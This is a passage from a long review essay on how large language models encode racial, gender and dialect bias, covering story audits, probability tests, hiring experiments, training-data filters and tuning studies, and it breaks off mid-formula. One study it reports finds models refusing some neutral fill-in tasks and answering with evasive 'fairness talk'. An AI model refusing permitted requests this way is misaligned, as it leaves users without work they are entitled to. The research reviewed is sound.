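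Nguyen and colleagues generated 292,500 new stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, giving the helper each of 195 nationalities in turn ("a star student from Iran"). Only 172 of these stories included a character of another nationality, and in all 172 that character was the one who needed help. Prompts with a helper from the United States produced the most of these stories, 21, followed by prompts with a helper from the Netherlands, with 6.

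They attribute the fall to the change of prompts rather than the change of model because, by their figures, stories with US helpers had a foreigner in need about equally often in both sets, 1.4 per cent in the new one and 1.8 per cent in the old. But the 1.8 per cent figure uses the wrong denominator, all 500,000 stories, when half of them had no helper. Dividing by the 250,000 that did gives 3.6 per cent. The newer model therefore produced this plot less than half as often, and some of the improvement may well be due to the model.

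The same article contains the best measure of whether some groups get a narrower range of lives. Its 50 scenarios provide 150 roles, such as a patient in need or a friend who learns poker. The variety of roles that a country's characters occupy can be expressed as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the characters in role i. If all 150 roles were equally common, H would be 7.23. For India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine together it was 2.75, which is the variety one would get from about seven equally common roles (2 to the power 2.75). Nearly 60 per cent of these characters were new employees with an American software developer as their mentor. A group of fourteen countries that includes France, Japan and Brazil scored 4.27, equivalent to 19 roles.

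Part of that gap arises because pooling fourteen countries leaves more room for variety than pooling four. A third group, made up of China, Mexico, Venezuela and four other countries, had the widest range, at 4.66, or 25 roles, yet its most common role was a struggling student in a language class. Measuring the variety of roles therefore does not establish their standing, or the reverse.

### The words that set a group apart

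Names and roles are coarse evidence about meaning. *Marked Personas* (2023) counted vocabulary, which is closer to what discourse analysts look for. It applies markedness, the idea Gillespie used, by comparing a model's descriptions of a marked group with its descriptions of the default groups. A word counts as distinctive of Black women only if it stands out against descriptions of both white people and men. Analysts don't have to list stereotypes beforehand, which partly answers the complaint that they find the themes they were looking for.

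The words "strength" and "resilience" were among those that set GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's portraits of women of colour apart. The study reported this a year before Bonil and colleagues collected their stories, and argued, much as they did, that praise for resilience can make hardship seem normal. It also had people write descriptions from the same prompts, and the models used racial stereotypes at a higher rate than the people did. The close readings lacked such a human comparison, though this one covers self-descriptions, not fiction.

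The theme of resilience may not be specific to race, since Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) found "gendered struggle narratives" in the admission essays for trans and non-binary applicants. To find a theme specific to Black women, a researcher would have to compare them with other groups that face discrimination as well as with white women.

Another way to measure narrowness is to compare how similar the texts about each group are to one another. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about white Americans. Its texts about women were also more alike than its texts about men, but only slightly. People also tend to see lower-status groups as uniform. The result bears directly on the premise that the models give some groups fewer kinds of lives,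 and the method doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular character, such as a grandmother, is a stereotype.

Finkley and colleagues found that talking animals in stories by more recent models were rarely female, a pattern that a list of stereotypes would miss. The male share differed greatly between models, at 65 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 34 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models often avoided giving an animal a gender by writing "it" or repeating "the pig". In the stories that used "he" or "she", about one in twenty of the models' gendered animals were female, compared with one in four in stories written by people. Melanie Walsh, a member of the team, told the University of Washington (2026) that the models were amplifying human biases and also "twisting them in strange, unexpected ways".

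"It" is an unobjectionable pronoun for a pig, so no single story here shows anything wrong. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found a related silence in Swedish and English stories, where models treated dominant identities as the default and safety measures could make identity itself an inappropriate subject. Silence is hard to use as evidence for a claim about discourse because a text can leave something out for many reasons, but the human baseline makes it usable in the animal stories.

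### Changing one word

Whole stories differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of one word. Matched prompts, which are identical except for one cue, make this easier. With an open model, a researcher can measure the probability of any given continuation without generating text.

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, used this approach on 16 models. They took their title and starting point from Butler, who argues that language makes some genders easy to imagine and others nearly impossible. They began prompts with phrases such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use.

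Their second equation, a log probability ratio (LPR), compares one ending after two matched openings:

LPR(s, g) = log P(g | s) − log P(g | s′)

Here g is the ending, s a female characteristic such as estrogen, and s′ the male characteristic that matches it. Suppose a model gave these probabilities, which are invented:

| Ending | After "estrogen" | After "testosterone" | LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | 0.020 | 0.005 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
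| a man | 0.004 | 0.016 | ln 0.25 = −1.39 |
| nonbinary | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |

A positive number means that the female characteristic makes the ending more likely. The equation compares each ending only with itself, so a word's general rarity cancels out. This is why "nonbinary" gets a positive score even though the model would almost never choose it.

On this measure, "a man" was associated with the male characteristics and "a woman" with the female ones. The pattern for "a man" became more consistent in larger models. The other five endings had no consistent pattern across the larger models.

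#### The score behind the size result

For the finding that drew most attention, Hafner and colleagues used a different equation. It gave each model one overall score for how closely it follows what they call the folk understanding of gender, in which male characteristics make someone a man and female characteristics make someone a woman. The score was 0.42 for T5-small, the smallest model, and 3.22 for Mixtral-8x7B, which is over 700 times larger. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by size and by score gave the same order.

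The printed formula cannot be the one that produced these numbers. It adds the logarithms of the 10 folk combinations, subtracts those of the other 60, and divides by 7, the number of endings. Hafner and colleagues say that a score above zero indicates the folk understanding. But if a model gave all 70 combinations the same probability of 0.001, and so favoured none, the formula would give about 49 instead of zero. It also could not give a score as low as 3.22 unless the model gave the folk combinations much lower probabilities than the rest, which is the reverse of what they report. The paper's appendix has no other formula, and the caption to the size chart lists six endings, while the text lists seven.

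The natural repair is to average each set before subtracting:

score = (mean log P of the 10 folk combinations) − (mean log P of the 60 others)

This does give zero when all the probabilities are equal. If the team calculated this using natural logarithms, Mixtral gave a folk combination about 25 times the probability of another one, and T5-small about one and a half times.

The repaired score is still flawed because it compares common words with rare ones. A model that ignored the sex characteristic completely might give "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 0.01 each after every opening, and the five other endings 0.0001 each. It would score 3.84, more than Mixtral, despite having learned no connection between testosterone and men. So the size chart may partly show that large models are better at predicting common phrases. The more consistent results for "a man" on the matched measure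 are better evidence that the association itself grows with size.

A similar problem affects the comparison with random nouns. In several models, "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" were less probable after "The person who has testosterone is" than a typical noun from a list that included "windscreen" and "pepperoni". Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may not have learned that these words describe people. But they chose the nouns by length, not frequency, and a model might give "two-spirit" a low probability because it rarely occurs in print. A fairer test would check whether "genderfluid" is more likely when the sentence is about a person than when it is about a car.

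#### Illnesses

The third equation repeats the matched comparison with 110 illnesses. It measures how much more likely a model is to produce an illness such as "depression" after "The person who is nonbinary has" than after "The person who is a man has". Across the model families, the likelihood of mental illnesses rose more than that of physical ones when the prompt named a trans or gender-diverse identity. For women, the pattern appeared in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral.

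Some of the details suggest crude associations between words. Body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance, was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times, possibly because its name resembles "gender dysphoria". In Mixtral's output, parasitic worms were a less likely complaint for trans people than for men, a difference doctors would not predict. Depression and anxiety are harder to judge because surveys find more of both among trans people, often in connection with how others treat them, and Hafner and colleagues did not compare their results with medical data. They found a connection between an identity and an illness, which the models could have learned from prejudice, from clinical research or from articles criticising the prejudice.

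#### Whether chatbots share the association

All 16 were open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and the team tested them as text predictors. People who use a current chatbot are talking to a model that a company has tuned at length. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes a small test in which ChatGPT 3.5 answered 11 questions about LGBTQ+ health and rights. In that test, 80 per cent of the answers were affirming and none were openly negative.

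Hafner (2025) argues in *Do language models have an issue with gender?* that such politeness is superficial and that tuning teaches a model not to "say the quiet part out loud". This may be right, but the audit cannot establish it because it did not compare any model before and after tuning. The visible text still matters a good deal for the claim about discourse. Readers never encounter an association that doesn't affect what a model writes, so it can't help to sustain a category.

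### Dialect as a hidden cue

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), from whom Hafner's team took the matched design, provide better evidence that models' open and covert stereotypes differ. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, they gave models up to GPT-4 the same content in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like. When a prompt mentioned Black people outright, the newer models chose mostly flattering adjectives. When only the dialect differed, they leaned towards words like "lazy" and "ignorant" for speakers of African American English. The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Hafner and colleagues summarise the result as showing that efforts to reduce bias had made the open stereotypes milder and the covert ones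 worse.

These models are now outdated, but the design is still the most direct test of the theory's prediction that a meaning can persist when the word for it is removed. The prompts never described anyone as "Black", and the judgements still followed an old stereotype.

Later work suggests that the gap between open and covert prejudice doesn't always run in that direction. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found prejudice in every model they tested, but more of it when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. Perhaps companies had worked to reduce prejudice tied to American racial labels but overlooked German dialect speakers. If so, the flattering adjectives in the American test reflect which prejudices the companies noticed, and the split between open and covert meanings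 should differ from group to group.

### Audits that favour women and Black candidates

One would most expect a racial or gender hierarchy to appear in hiring, and researchers have run many matched tests that vary the names on CVs. In an early test that fitted this expectation, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used embedding models to match CVs with job adverts. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of the tests and women's names in only 11 per cent.

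Chat models, which developers tune much more heavily, have given different answers:

- Rozado (2025) showed 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, with a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, then swapped the names. All 22 preferred the women overall. When the models scored each CV alone, the difference nearly vanished.
- Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than similar men, while Black men scored lower than similar white men. The gaps would change someone's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.
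- Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias with simple prompts. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

These careful experiments refute the simple claim that LLMs always rank Black people and women below white people and men. They also refute any version of the discourse claim in which "hierarchical" means that the same groups come last at everything.

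Hiring experiments do not test the claim about the range of lives, because the CV already describes the life and the model only accepts or rejects the applicant. A model could invite every Black applicant to an interview and still write only about Black people's resilience in other tasks. The preference for women has a parallel in Shieh and colleagues' school stories, where women were usually the stars. The discourse claim is therefore limited to what models write about people when the prompt leaves the content open. Whether they favour one group in a particular decision is a separate question.

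A defender could attribute the favourable decisions to a discourse too, that of corporate diversity, but this is one possible explanation among several. Careers pages are full of its language, and Karvonen and Marks got their effect partly by quoting them. But an instruction to be highly selective, which contains none of that language, also produced the effect, and the models did not mention race or gender when they wrote out their reasoning. A company's efforts to avoid lawsuits might lead to the same decisions.

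#### What would count against the claim

This reply also seems to mean that no possible result could count against the claim, which is the same weakness that the premise about readers had. A model that rejects Black candidates would count as performing a racist discourse, and one that prefers them would count as performing a diversity discourse.

At the least, the claim predicts that matched prompts will produce different distributions of roles, motives or plots for different groups. If a few thousand matched stories about Black and white women from a current model differed no more than two batches from the same prompt, the claim would be false for that model and that task. The premise that the stories give Black women narrower lives could also be false on its own, if their stories turned out to be at least as varied as white women's.

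The diversity explanation can be tested in a similar way. If it is right, the preference for Black candidates should shrink when the company's page mentions only profit and grow when it mentions inclusion. The preference should also be weaker in a language whose job adverts rarely mention diversity. If it stays the same throughout, defenders of the explanation should drop it rather than look for a third discourse.

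The first prediction has held up fairly well so far. The models of 2023 treated different names very differently, and later models still do so in some tasks. But none of the studies described here has repeated Shieh and colleagues' full design on the leading models of 2026, and GPT-4.1 Nano's results suggest that at least one older pattern has weakened.

### Whether the models only report the facts

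A blunter objection is that all the counts are correct, but perhaps the models simply reproduce how the world is. A reader of AI Snake Oil, a blog about the limits of AI, commented that people may find real distributions problematic, but training a system to misrepresent them does not change them. On this view, if the students who struggle in an American school are more often recent immigrants than natives, a story in which an immigrant struggles is a fair guess.

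*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* examined how English text associates combinations of gender, race and class with jobs and character traits, and found that these stereotypes are consistent with data on the United States. It also found that the text mentions powerful groups most often, while others hardly appear. A model trained on this text could therefore be roughly right about what a group does but badly wrong about how large the group is.

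The objection is strongest against the sex and gender result. Most people with XY chromosomes call themselves men, and a large model may associate the two more strongly because it has learned this fact better. Hafner and colleagues would reply that most is not all, and that a model that gives every other ending almost no probability treats a common pattern as a definition. Their figures cannot settle this. Showing that a model exaggerates would require comparing its probabilities with the actual proportion of people with XY chromosomes who are trans women or non-binary, which is small.

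For the stories, the objection mostly fails. If Latino pupils really were three times as likely as others to fall behind in science, a faithful model would give Juan about three struggling roles for every star role, and he would still be the star in hundreds of stories. Claude 2.0 made him the star once in 1,381. Shieh and colleagues write in a 2025 summary of their work that the bias "far exceeds" real inequality. Their census comparison shows this for omission. They did not compare the struggling students with school records, but no plausible difference in school results would produce a ratio like Juan's.

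A model may exaggerate a modest majority into nearly everyone simply because it gives the most common answer each time it is asked for a typical case. This explains some results, but not those where the model's most frequent answer is not the most common one in the population. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* had two models generate 250 patients each for a British setting. Men are 49 per cent of the UK population, so a model that always chose the majority would have generated only women. Instead, men made up 65 per cent of GPT-3.5's patients and 93 per cent of those from a GPT-4 model.

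Even if the models' stories were accurate, that would not refute the discourse claim, because a short story includes very few of the things that are true of a person. Raj, a character GPT-4 invented for one of the mentoring prompts, is a gifted programmer from India. He is also shy, far from home and in need of an American mentor, who becomes like a father to him. There are surely real people like Raj, but there are also Indian programmers who manage Americans, and migration statistics don't determine which of them a writer should choose. Bonil and colleagues concede that their heroines' lives may be realistic, so proof of realism would not affect their argument about choice, but it would refute the charge that LLMs amplify what they repeat.

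## Tracing the meanings to data, tuning and deployment

To tell whether an LLM amplifies what it repeats, researchers must know what its developers put into it, and most companies keep that private. Much of the evidence therefore comes from OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training texts and copies of the model saved after each stage. Researchers can change one of the conditions of production, the circumstances that determine what can be said in a text and what it can mean, then repeat that part of the training and compare the outputs.

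### Swapping "he" and "she"

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with pronouns. They asked the model OLMo 2 which person the pronoun meant in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". For many jobs, the model answered correctly only when the pronoun matched the more common gender. The team then took a batch of training documents and reversed the pronouns in those that mentioned these jobs, so that "he" became "she" on a page about a developer. They trained one copy of the model on the altered batch and another on the original, and kept everything else the same.

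The bias shrank in both model sizes tested, for typically male and typically female jobs alike. The researchers trained each version three times because identical training runs can give different results. Only the pronouns differed between versions, which is good evidence that they caused the change.

The experiment covers only a short period early in training, and choosing between a developer and a designer is very different from writing a story. But few of the documents can have stated that developers are men. They mostly used "he" in passing, and this affected what the model learned. Pêcheux thought people absorb the preconstructed, which is what sentences take for granted, in much the same way.

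Retraining is expensive, so other researchers count instead. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, the training collection of the first OLMo, for sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. The untuned OLMo followed the same pattern and made women slightly rarer still. (The small models in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) also had a male-centred bias after training on texts that mentioned men more.)

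This looks like the amplification that Bonil and colleagues alleged. But Thaler and colleagues counted words in the corpus and whole responses in the output, excluding responses that mentioned both genders. A slight difference between the two figures could come from how they counted.

### What the filters remove

Developers decide which texts to keep before training starts. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, leaves out pages that contain a word from a block list. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for African American Language, the variety that many Black Americans speak, in versions of C4 with and without the block list. Their counts imply that the list removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those that a classifier identified as African American Language. Most of the 16 automatic filters they tested were also more likely to keep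 texts in mainstream white English.

The remaining text is an odd sample. The classifier labelled 0.07 per cent of C4 as African American Language, but the true share may be lower. Three speakers of the variety checked some of these documents and found its features in fewer than half, and in only 23 per cent of those classified with the highest confidence. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names. Some of the texts came from companies' social media accounts, so a marketing department may have written phrases that appear to come from a Black speaker.

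Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of these texts in C4 may reinforce stereotypes or be unsuitable for an LLM to generate. That figure is unreliable because their three readers hardly agreed on which texts were stereotypical. The team also did not test any model's output. The dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured may come partly from training on lyrics and imitations, but this is an inference.

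### More women, much the same jobs

The institute tunes OLMo first on example answers, then on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Newer versions are also rewarded, in a final step, on tasks that a program can check. Thaler and colleagues found that tuning reversed the shortage of women in the first OLMo, and that the fully tuned version over-represented them in most jobs. The stereotypes partly moved to other jobs. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is a single gender, the gender imbalance fell from 0.38 to 0.00 in protective services but rose from 0.02 to 0.37 in healthcare support.

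The tuning texts do not obviously explain the shift, because even the preferred answers mentioned men more than women, though by a smaller margin than the rejected answers. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If they are right, a model can shift towards women even when its tuning texts mention men more, so a simple count of pronouns in those texts would lead to the wrong prediction.

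Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tracked OLMo 3 through each training step using 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt left the gender open, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after training on the example answers as in the untuned model. They rose to 2.8 times the untuned model's odds after the preference pairs and 3.1 times after the final step. If the untuned model wrote about women half the time for a given job, the final model would do so about three quarters of the time. The order of the jobs stayed stereotyped, however, and the odds of a female carpenter were less than a hundredth of those of a female artist.

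Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the example answers and did not find it. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7 per cent, and most of the 15 jobs appeared more often with men. So they know at which stage the change happens, but not which part of that stage causes it.

When the prompt stated the gender, tuning also affected how varied the stories were. The researchers measured variety by the average distance between the embeddings of stories from the same prompt. In the untuned model, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men. After every step of tuning, stories about men were much more varied than in the untuned model, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became only a little more varied at first, and by the end showed no significant increase over the untuned model. By these figures, stories about men became more varied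 than stories about women. The difference mostly disappeared when the prompt didn't mention gender.

This finding comes close to the premise that the models give some groups a narrower range of lives, and it traces the narrowing to tuning. However, distances between embeddings don't show which kinds of life are missing, and the study did not vary race. The untuned model also got a different prompt, a first-person description to complete, but this was true for both men and women, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

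### Black as a colour and as a race

Tuning can remove most open racial stereotypes from a model's answers to direct questions. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, before and after tuning. They asked how far it agreed with statements linking, for example, black to "revolver" and white to "wallet". The untuned model gave biased answers 49.6 per cent of the time and the tuned one 8.1 per cent. But when they told the model to pair the words itself, the share of pairings that put black with weapons, guilt or unpleasant traits rose from 64.1 per cent before tuning to 91.4 per cent after.

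Sun and colleagues looked for the reason inside a smaller Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They took the model's internal numbers for "black" and "white" in the pairing prompts and inserted them into a prompt that asked whether a blank stood for a race or a colour. The answer leaned towards colour when the numbers came from the tuned model and was about even when they came from the untuned one. Replacing the numbers in the pairing prompts with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Retraining the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race lowered the figure to 42 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random pairing.

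Both changes worked best in the early layers, the first stages of the model's computation. *BiasEdit* (2025) also traced gender and race bias to the early layers of GPT-2, a much older model.

These experiments show that altering how a model represents race can alter what it writes, but not that tuning made it more prejudiced against Black people. The model may have linked "black" with revolvers simply because revolvers are often black. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the tuned 70B model produced almost the same result, 93.6 per cent. When it had to pair names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure dropped to 38.5 per cent, meaning the model gave the negative word to the white name more often.

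Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. Discourse analysts may accept that, since they think meaning depends partly on the reader, but the result for names is more relevant to a story about a person. The 431 examples also taught more than the sense of a word, because the answers included statements about workplace discrimination.

Tuning may also block insults more reliably than compliments. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, sentences with a blank for a social group. On race, the models refused 13.6 per cent of the negative descriptions and 3.4 per cent of the positive ones. On caste, the figures were 8.7 and 1.0 per cent, so a model was more likely to refuse to say who is "polluted" than who is "pure". Removing only the insults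 would leave in place the compliments that rank some groups above others.

There are reasons to be cautious about this study. Its researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools. They tested no model before tuning, so they only infer that tuning caused the asymmetry. They also conclude that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious, but in one of their most obvious tests, which asked models to choose between two groups for a position, 98 per cent of the answers the models gave were stereotyped.

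### Where the uplifting story comes from

The measurements so far don't support attributing Ana's courage and Amara's legacy to tuning, although that seems plausible because a rater may well prefer a heroine who triumphs to one who gives up. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,353 published stories partway through and had four saved versions of a larger OLMo continue them. Tuning gave the continuations less conflict, less surprise and more neutral sentences. It also made them more alike in style, whether the original came from *The New Yorker* or a self-publishing website.

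Positive sentiment fell after tuning in Gadhia and colleagues' narratives, perhaps partly because the prompt asked the tuned versions to cover a worker's challenges. But neither study found that tuning made the stories happier. The origin of the uplifting Black heroine remains unclear, because an emotionally flat story can still end with a lesson and neither team compared Black and white characters.

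A few tuning texts may be enough to establish a stock plot. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four small, current models for a story 20,000 times. Eleven words, among them "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", turned up in such numbers that 88.3 per cent of the stories contained at least one. The researchers then looked for the same words in novels and in OLMo's training texts. These are the rates per million words:

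| Source | Elias | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pre-training texts | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the tuning texts | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Generated stories | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |

OLMo's tuning texts contained 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 used any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that tuning steers models away from the sexual content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, which leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. This is a guess, because they did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories. If it is right, a small number of inoffensive stories can supply the plot that almost everyone gets. Wise grandmothers are also inoffensive characters, but Hamilton and Mimno did not look for them.

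### Resnik's balloon

The linguist Philip Resnik thinks that attempts to repair LLMs will keep failing. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from what makes a language model good, which is how closely its probabilities match those of human writing. The standard measure of the mismatch is

D = Σ P_L(w) log [P_L(w) / P_M(w)]

where P_L(w) is the probability of a text w in human writing and P_M(w) is its probability in the model. D is zero only when the two match exactly. A model less prejudiced than the writing it learned from would therefore score worse.

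Resnik then considers three true statements about nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The other two happen to be true, but only the blue clothes are an acceptable basis for guessing someone's job. It would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In text, however, all three are just regularities, and Resnik argues that a model has no way to distinguish the ones that are acceptable to use.

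Deleting the offending sentences would not help much, because a model also learns indirect connections. Resnik's example is *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which rarely appear together but both appear near the word "outnumbered". Tuning is limited too, because developers penalise the model for moving too far from its original version. Without that penalty, it might start to produce gibberish. Resnik compares tuning to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else.

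Several of the experiments support this. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested how OLMo 2 learns facts by removing every document in a batch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. The model still did far better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. It stopped learning the facts only when they removed every document that mentioned either half, up to 44 per cent of the batch. Llama's rising share of biased pairings and the shift in healthcare support both look like bulges.

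Other results count against the balloon comparison. The swapped pronouns show that a particular bias depends on which text the developers use, and Resnik concedes that the argument assumes a vast and mostly unselected collection. When Sun and colleagues retrained the early layers of the smaller Llama, it produced fewer biased pairings. Biased answers to direct questions also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent, as did bias on a standard question-answering test, from 46.5 to 26.4 per cent. However, the model failed to give a clear answer 3.7 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent.

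Resnik could reply that the problem has moved somewhere nobody has measured. That may be true, but the reply would fit any result, and Resnik admits to offering no proof. The lighthouse stories raise a different difficulty. Human writing contains few lighthouse keepers called Elias, so a model's habits can evidently come from something other than the distribution of the text. Any model trained this way will probably have some harmful bias, but that doesn't mean developers can't remove a particular one.

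Resnik suggests building systems that separate a word's standing meaning from what it conveys in context, since the standing meaning of "nurse" does not include gender. Pêcheux would probably have resisted this, as he resisted Frege's hope for a better-made language.

### Settings, instructions and "bias negotiation"

Companies set further conditions, such as temperature, when they turn a model into a product. Gadhia and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced the odds of a female character in the narratives they studied, while Thaler and colleagues found that such settings made little practical difference.

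The system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's words, could matter more. An instruction to be inclusive can affect a story just as the word "Black" can. A researcher would have to run the same request under different instructions to measure its influence. The effect of a conversation's language is harder to isolate. In Bonil and colleagues' study, the heroines moved to Africa when the prompt was in English, but changing the language also changes which training texts and tuning the model draws on.

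Some companies also write principles for their models to follow. Resnik objects that a small group of technologists chooses these principles informally, and cites Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, want such choices to be explicit. They argue that there is "no neutral default", because a model has to treat some facts about a situation as relevant before it can respond. If teachers and clinicians tend to miss a condition in girls, a model that ignores a child's gender is likely to miss it too.

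The usual approach, which they call bias mitigation, measures harmful associations in the output and suppresses them. Their alternative, bias negotiation, would train a model to consider which identities might matter, explain what it is treating as relevant, ask for missing context and invite correction. When they interviewed several chatbots, they found early signs of this, such as careful wording about group tendencies, but also generic "fairness talk" that avoided hard choices. Versions of Claude 3 at first answered firmly that everyone should be treated as a unique individual.

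One objection is that the proposal licenses stereotyping. In another demonstration, Dunivin and colleagues had GPT-4 use its assumptions about how men and women express emotion to work out who had written reviews of doctors, and its accuracy improved. They say they don't want to endorse the stereotype. But a guest who assumes that the woman in the dress is a nurse could also claim to be right more often than not. A careful clinician, unlike the guest, uses a statistic as a reason to look harder rather than as a way to avoid asking.

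The interviews are also weak evidence. Resnik warns that a system's direct answers need not reveal anything about its underlying biases. The tuned Llama, for example, rejected the open stereotypes but still produced the pairings.

The claim that there is no neutral default seems right for stories. A heroine without a stated race still needs a name, a home and a family, and readers will draw conclusions from them. Negotiation would be tiresome if a teacher had to answer questions about identity before every story. A model could instead mention its assumptions and offer a different version.

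### What the mirror leaves out

Defenders of LLMs can say that a model only mirrors its training data. On this view, both the meaning of Ana's sentence and the responsibility for it belong to the novelists, teachers and activists who wrote similar sentences. Models sometimes generate the same explanation. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* asked for an explanation of the skew in a batch of stories, and plain prompts often produced answers such as "patterns in training data". That phrase is common in discussions of AI, and its appearance in a model's answer is not evidence of where the skew came from.

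The objection that models only mirror what people write is partly right. The untuned OLMo kept close to its corpus, and the swapped pronouns show that what people write shapes what a model learns. But C4's block list removed a third of the texts classified as African American Language because of the words they used. Models have also turned a few thousand stories into the plot that most users get, and tripled the odds that a worker in their output is a woman.

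These additions matter because the discourse claim is about how regularly a plot recurs. A novelist who gives a Black heroine a wise grandmother makes that choice for only one book. A model repeats the plot almost every time someone asks for such a heroine, and how often it does so depends on selection, weighting and tuning. The original writers supplied the meanings, but the developers are responsible for much of the repetition, even if they didn't intend it.

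The evidence for each link varies a great deal:

| Link | How researchers know |
|---|---|
| Pronouns in the training texts affect gender bias | Experiment, on a pronoun test early in training |
| A block list removes African American Language | Direct comparison of the collections; any effect on outputs is inferred |
| Tuning changes the share and variety of female characters | Comparison of the same model at successive stages, with different prompts for the untuned version |
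| Particular tuning texts cause a stock plot | Inferred from counts |
| Internal features for race affect word pairings | Experiment, in one small model |
| System prompts and written rules affect racialised plots | Inferred from how LLMs work |

None of these researchers changed how the training texts explain a Black woman's character and then counted how often grandmothers appeared in the model's stories. Someone could do this with an open model by finding the passages that trace a Black heroine's strength to her ancestors, rewriting them to give her another reason to be strong or a different trait altogether, and retraining the model. If the retrained model still wrote stories in which Amara hears from her grandmother, the plot must have come from something other than those passages.

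## Whether a model has an ideological position or echoes the prompt

Even if that experiment showed where the grandmother came from, calling her story ideological would still suggest that someone tells it from a position. Bonil and colleagues deny that LLMs take positions and claim only that the outputs bear the marks of one. Researchers can test whether those marks stay the same when the prompt changes. Most have tested party politics, so their results concern ideology in the everyday sense of political opinions. A model could agree with every anti-racist statement on a questionnaire and still give each Black heroine the same plot. However, the tests do show how stable a model's stance is across prompts.

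### How a questionnaire can manufacture an opinion

Many of these studies use the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire of 62 statements. Respondents must choose "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree" for each one. The answers produce two scores from −10 to 10, one on an economic axis from left to right and the other on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

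Not allowing a model to decline to answer can be enough to make it appear to have an opinion. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model writing freely would avoid taking a side 90 per cent of the time, agree 6 per cent of the time and disagree 4 per cent. If the test accepts only agreement or disagreement, the split becomes 60 to 40. At a temperature near zero, the model then agrees every time, and the researcher records a firm, consistent opinion.

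Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let models answer in their own words. They wrote 105 statements about American economic and social policy and tested GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model. They used three versions of each model: the released one, one they had trained further towards liberal views, and one they had trained further towards conservative views. Every version responded to every statement 105 times. Another LLM sorted the responses into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

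To score them, the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows for some questions being harder or more revealing than others. The first step estimates how likely a model is to refuse statement i:

P(refusal) = exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

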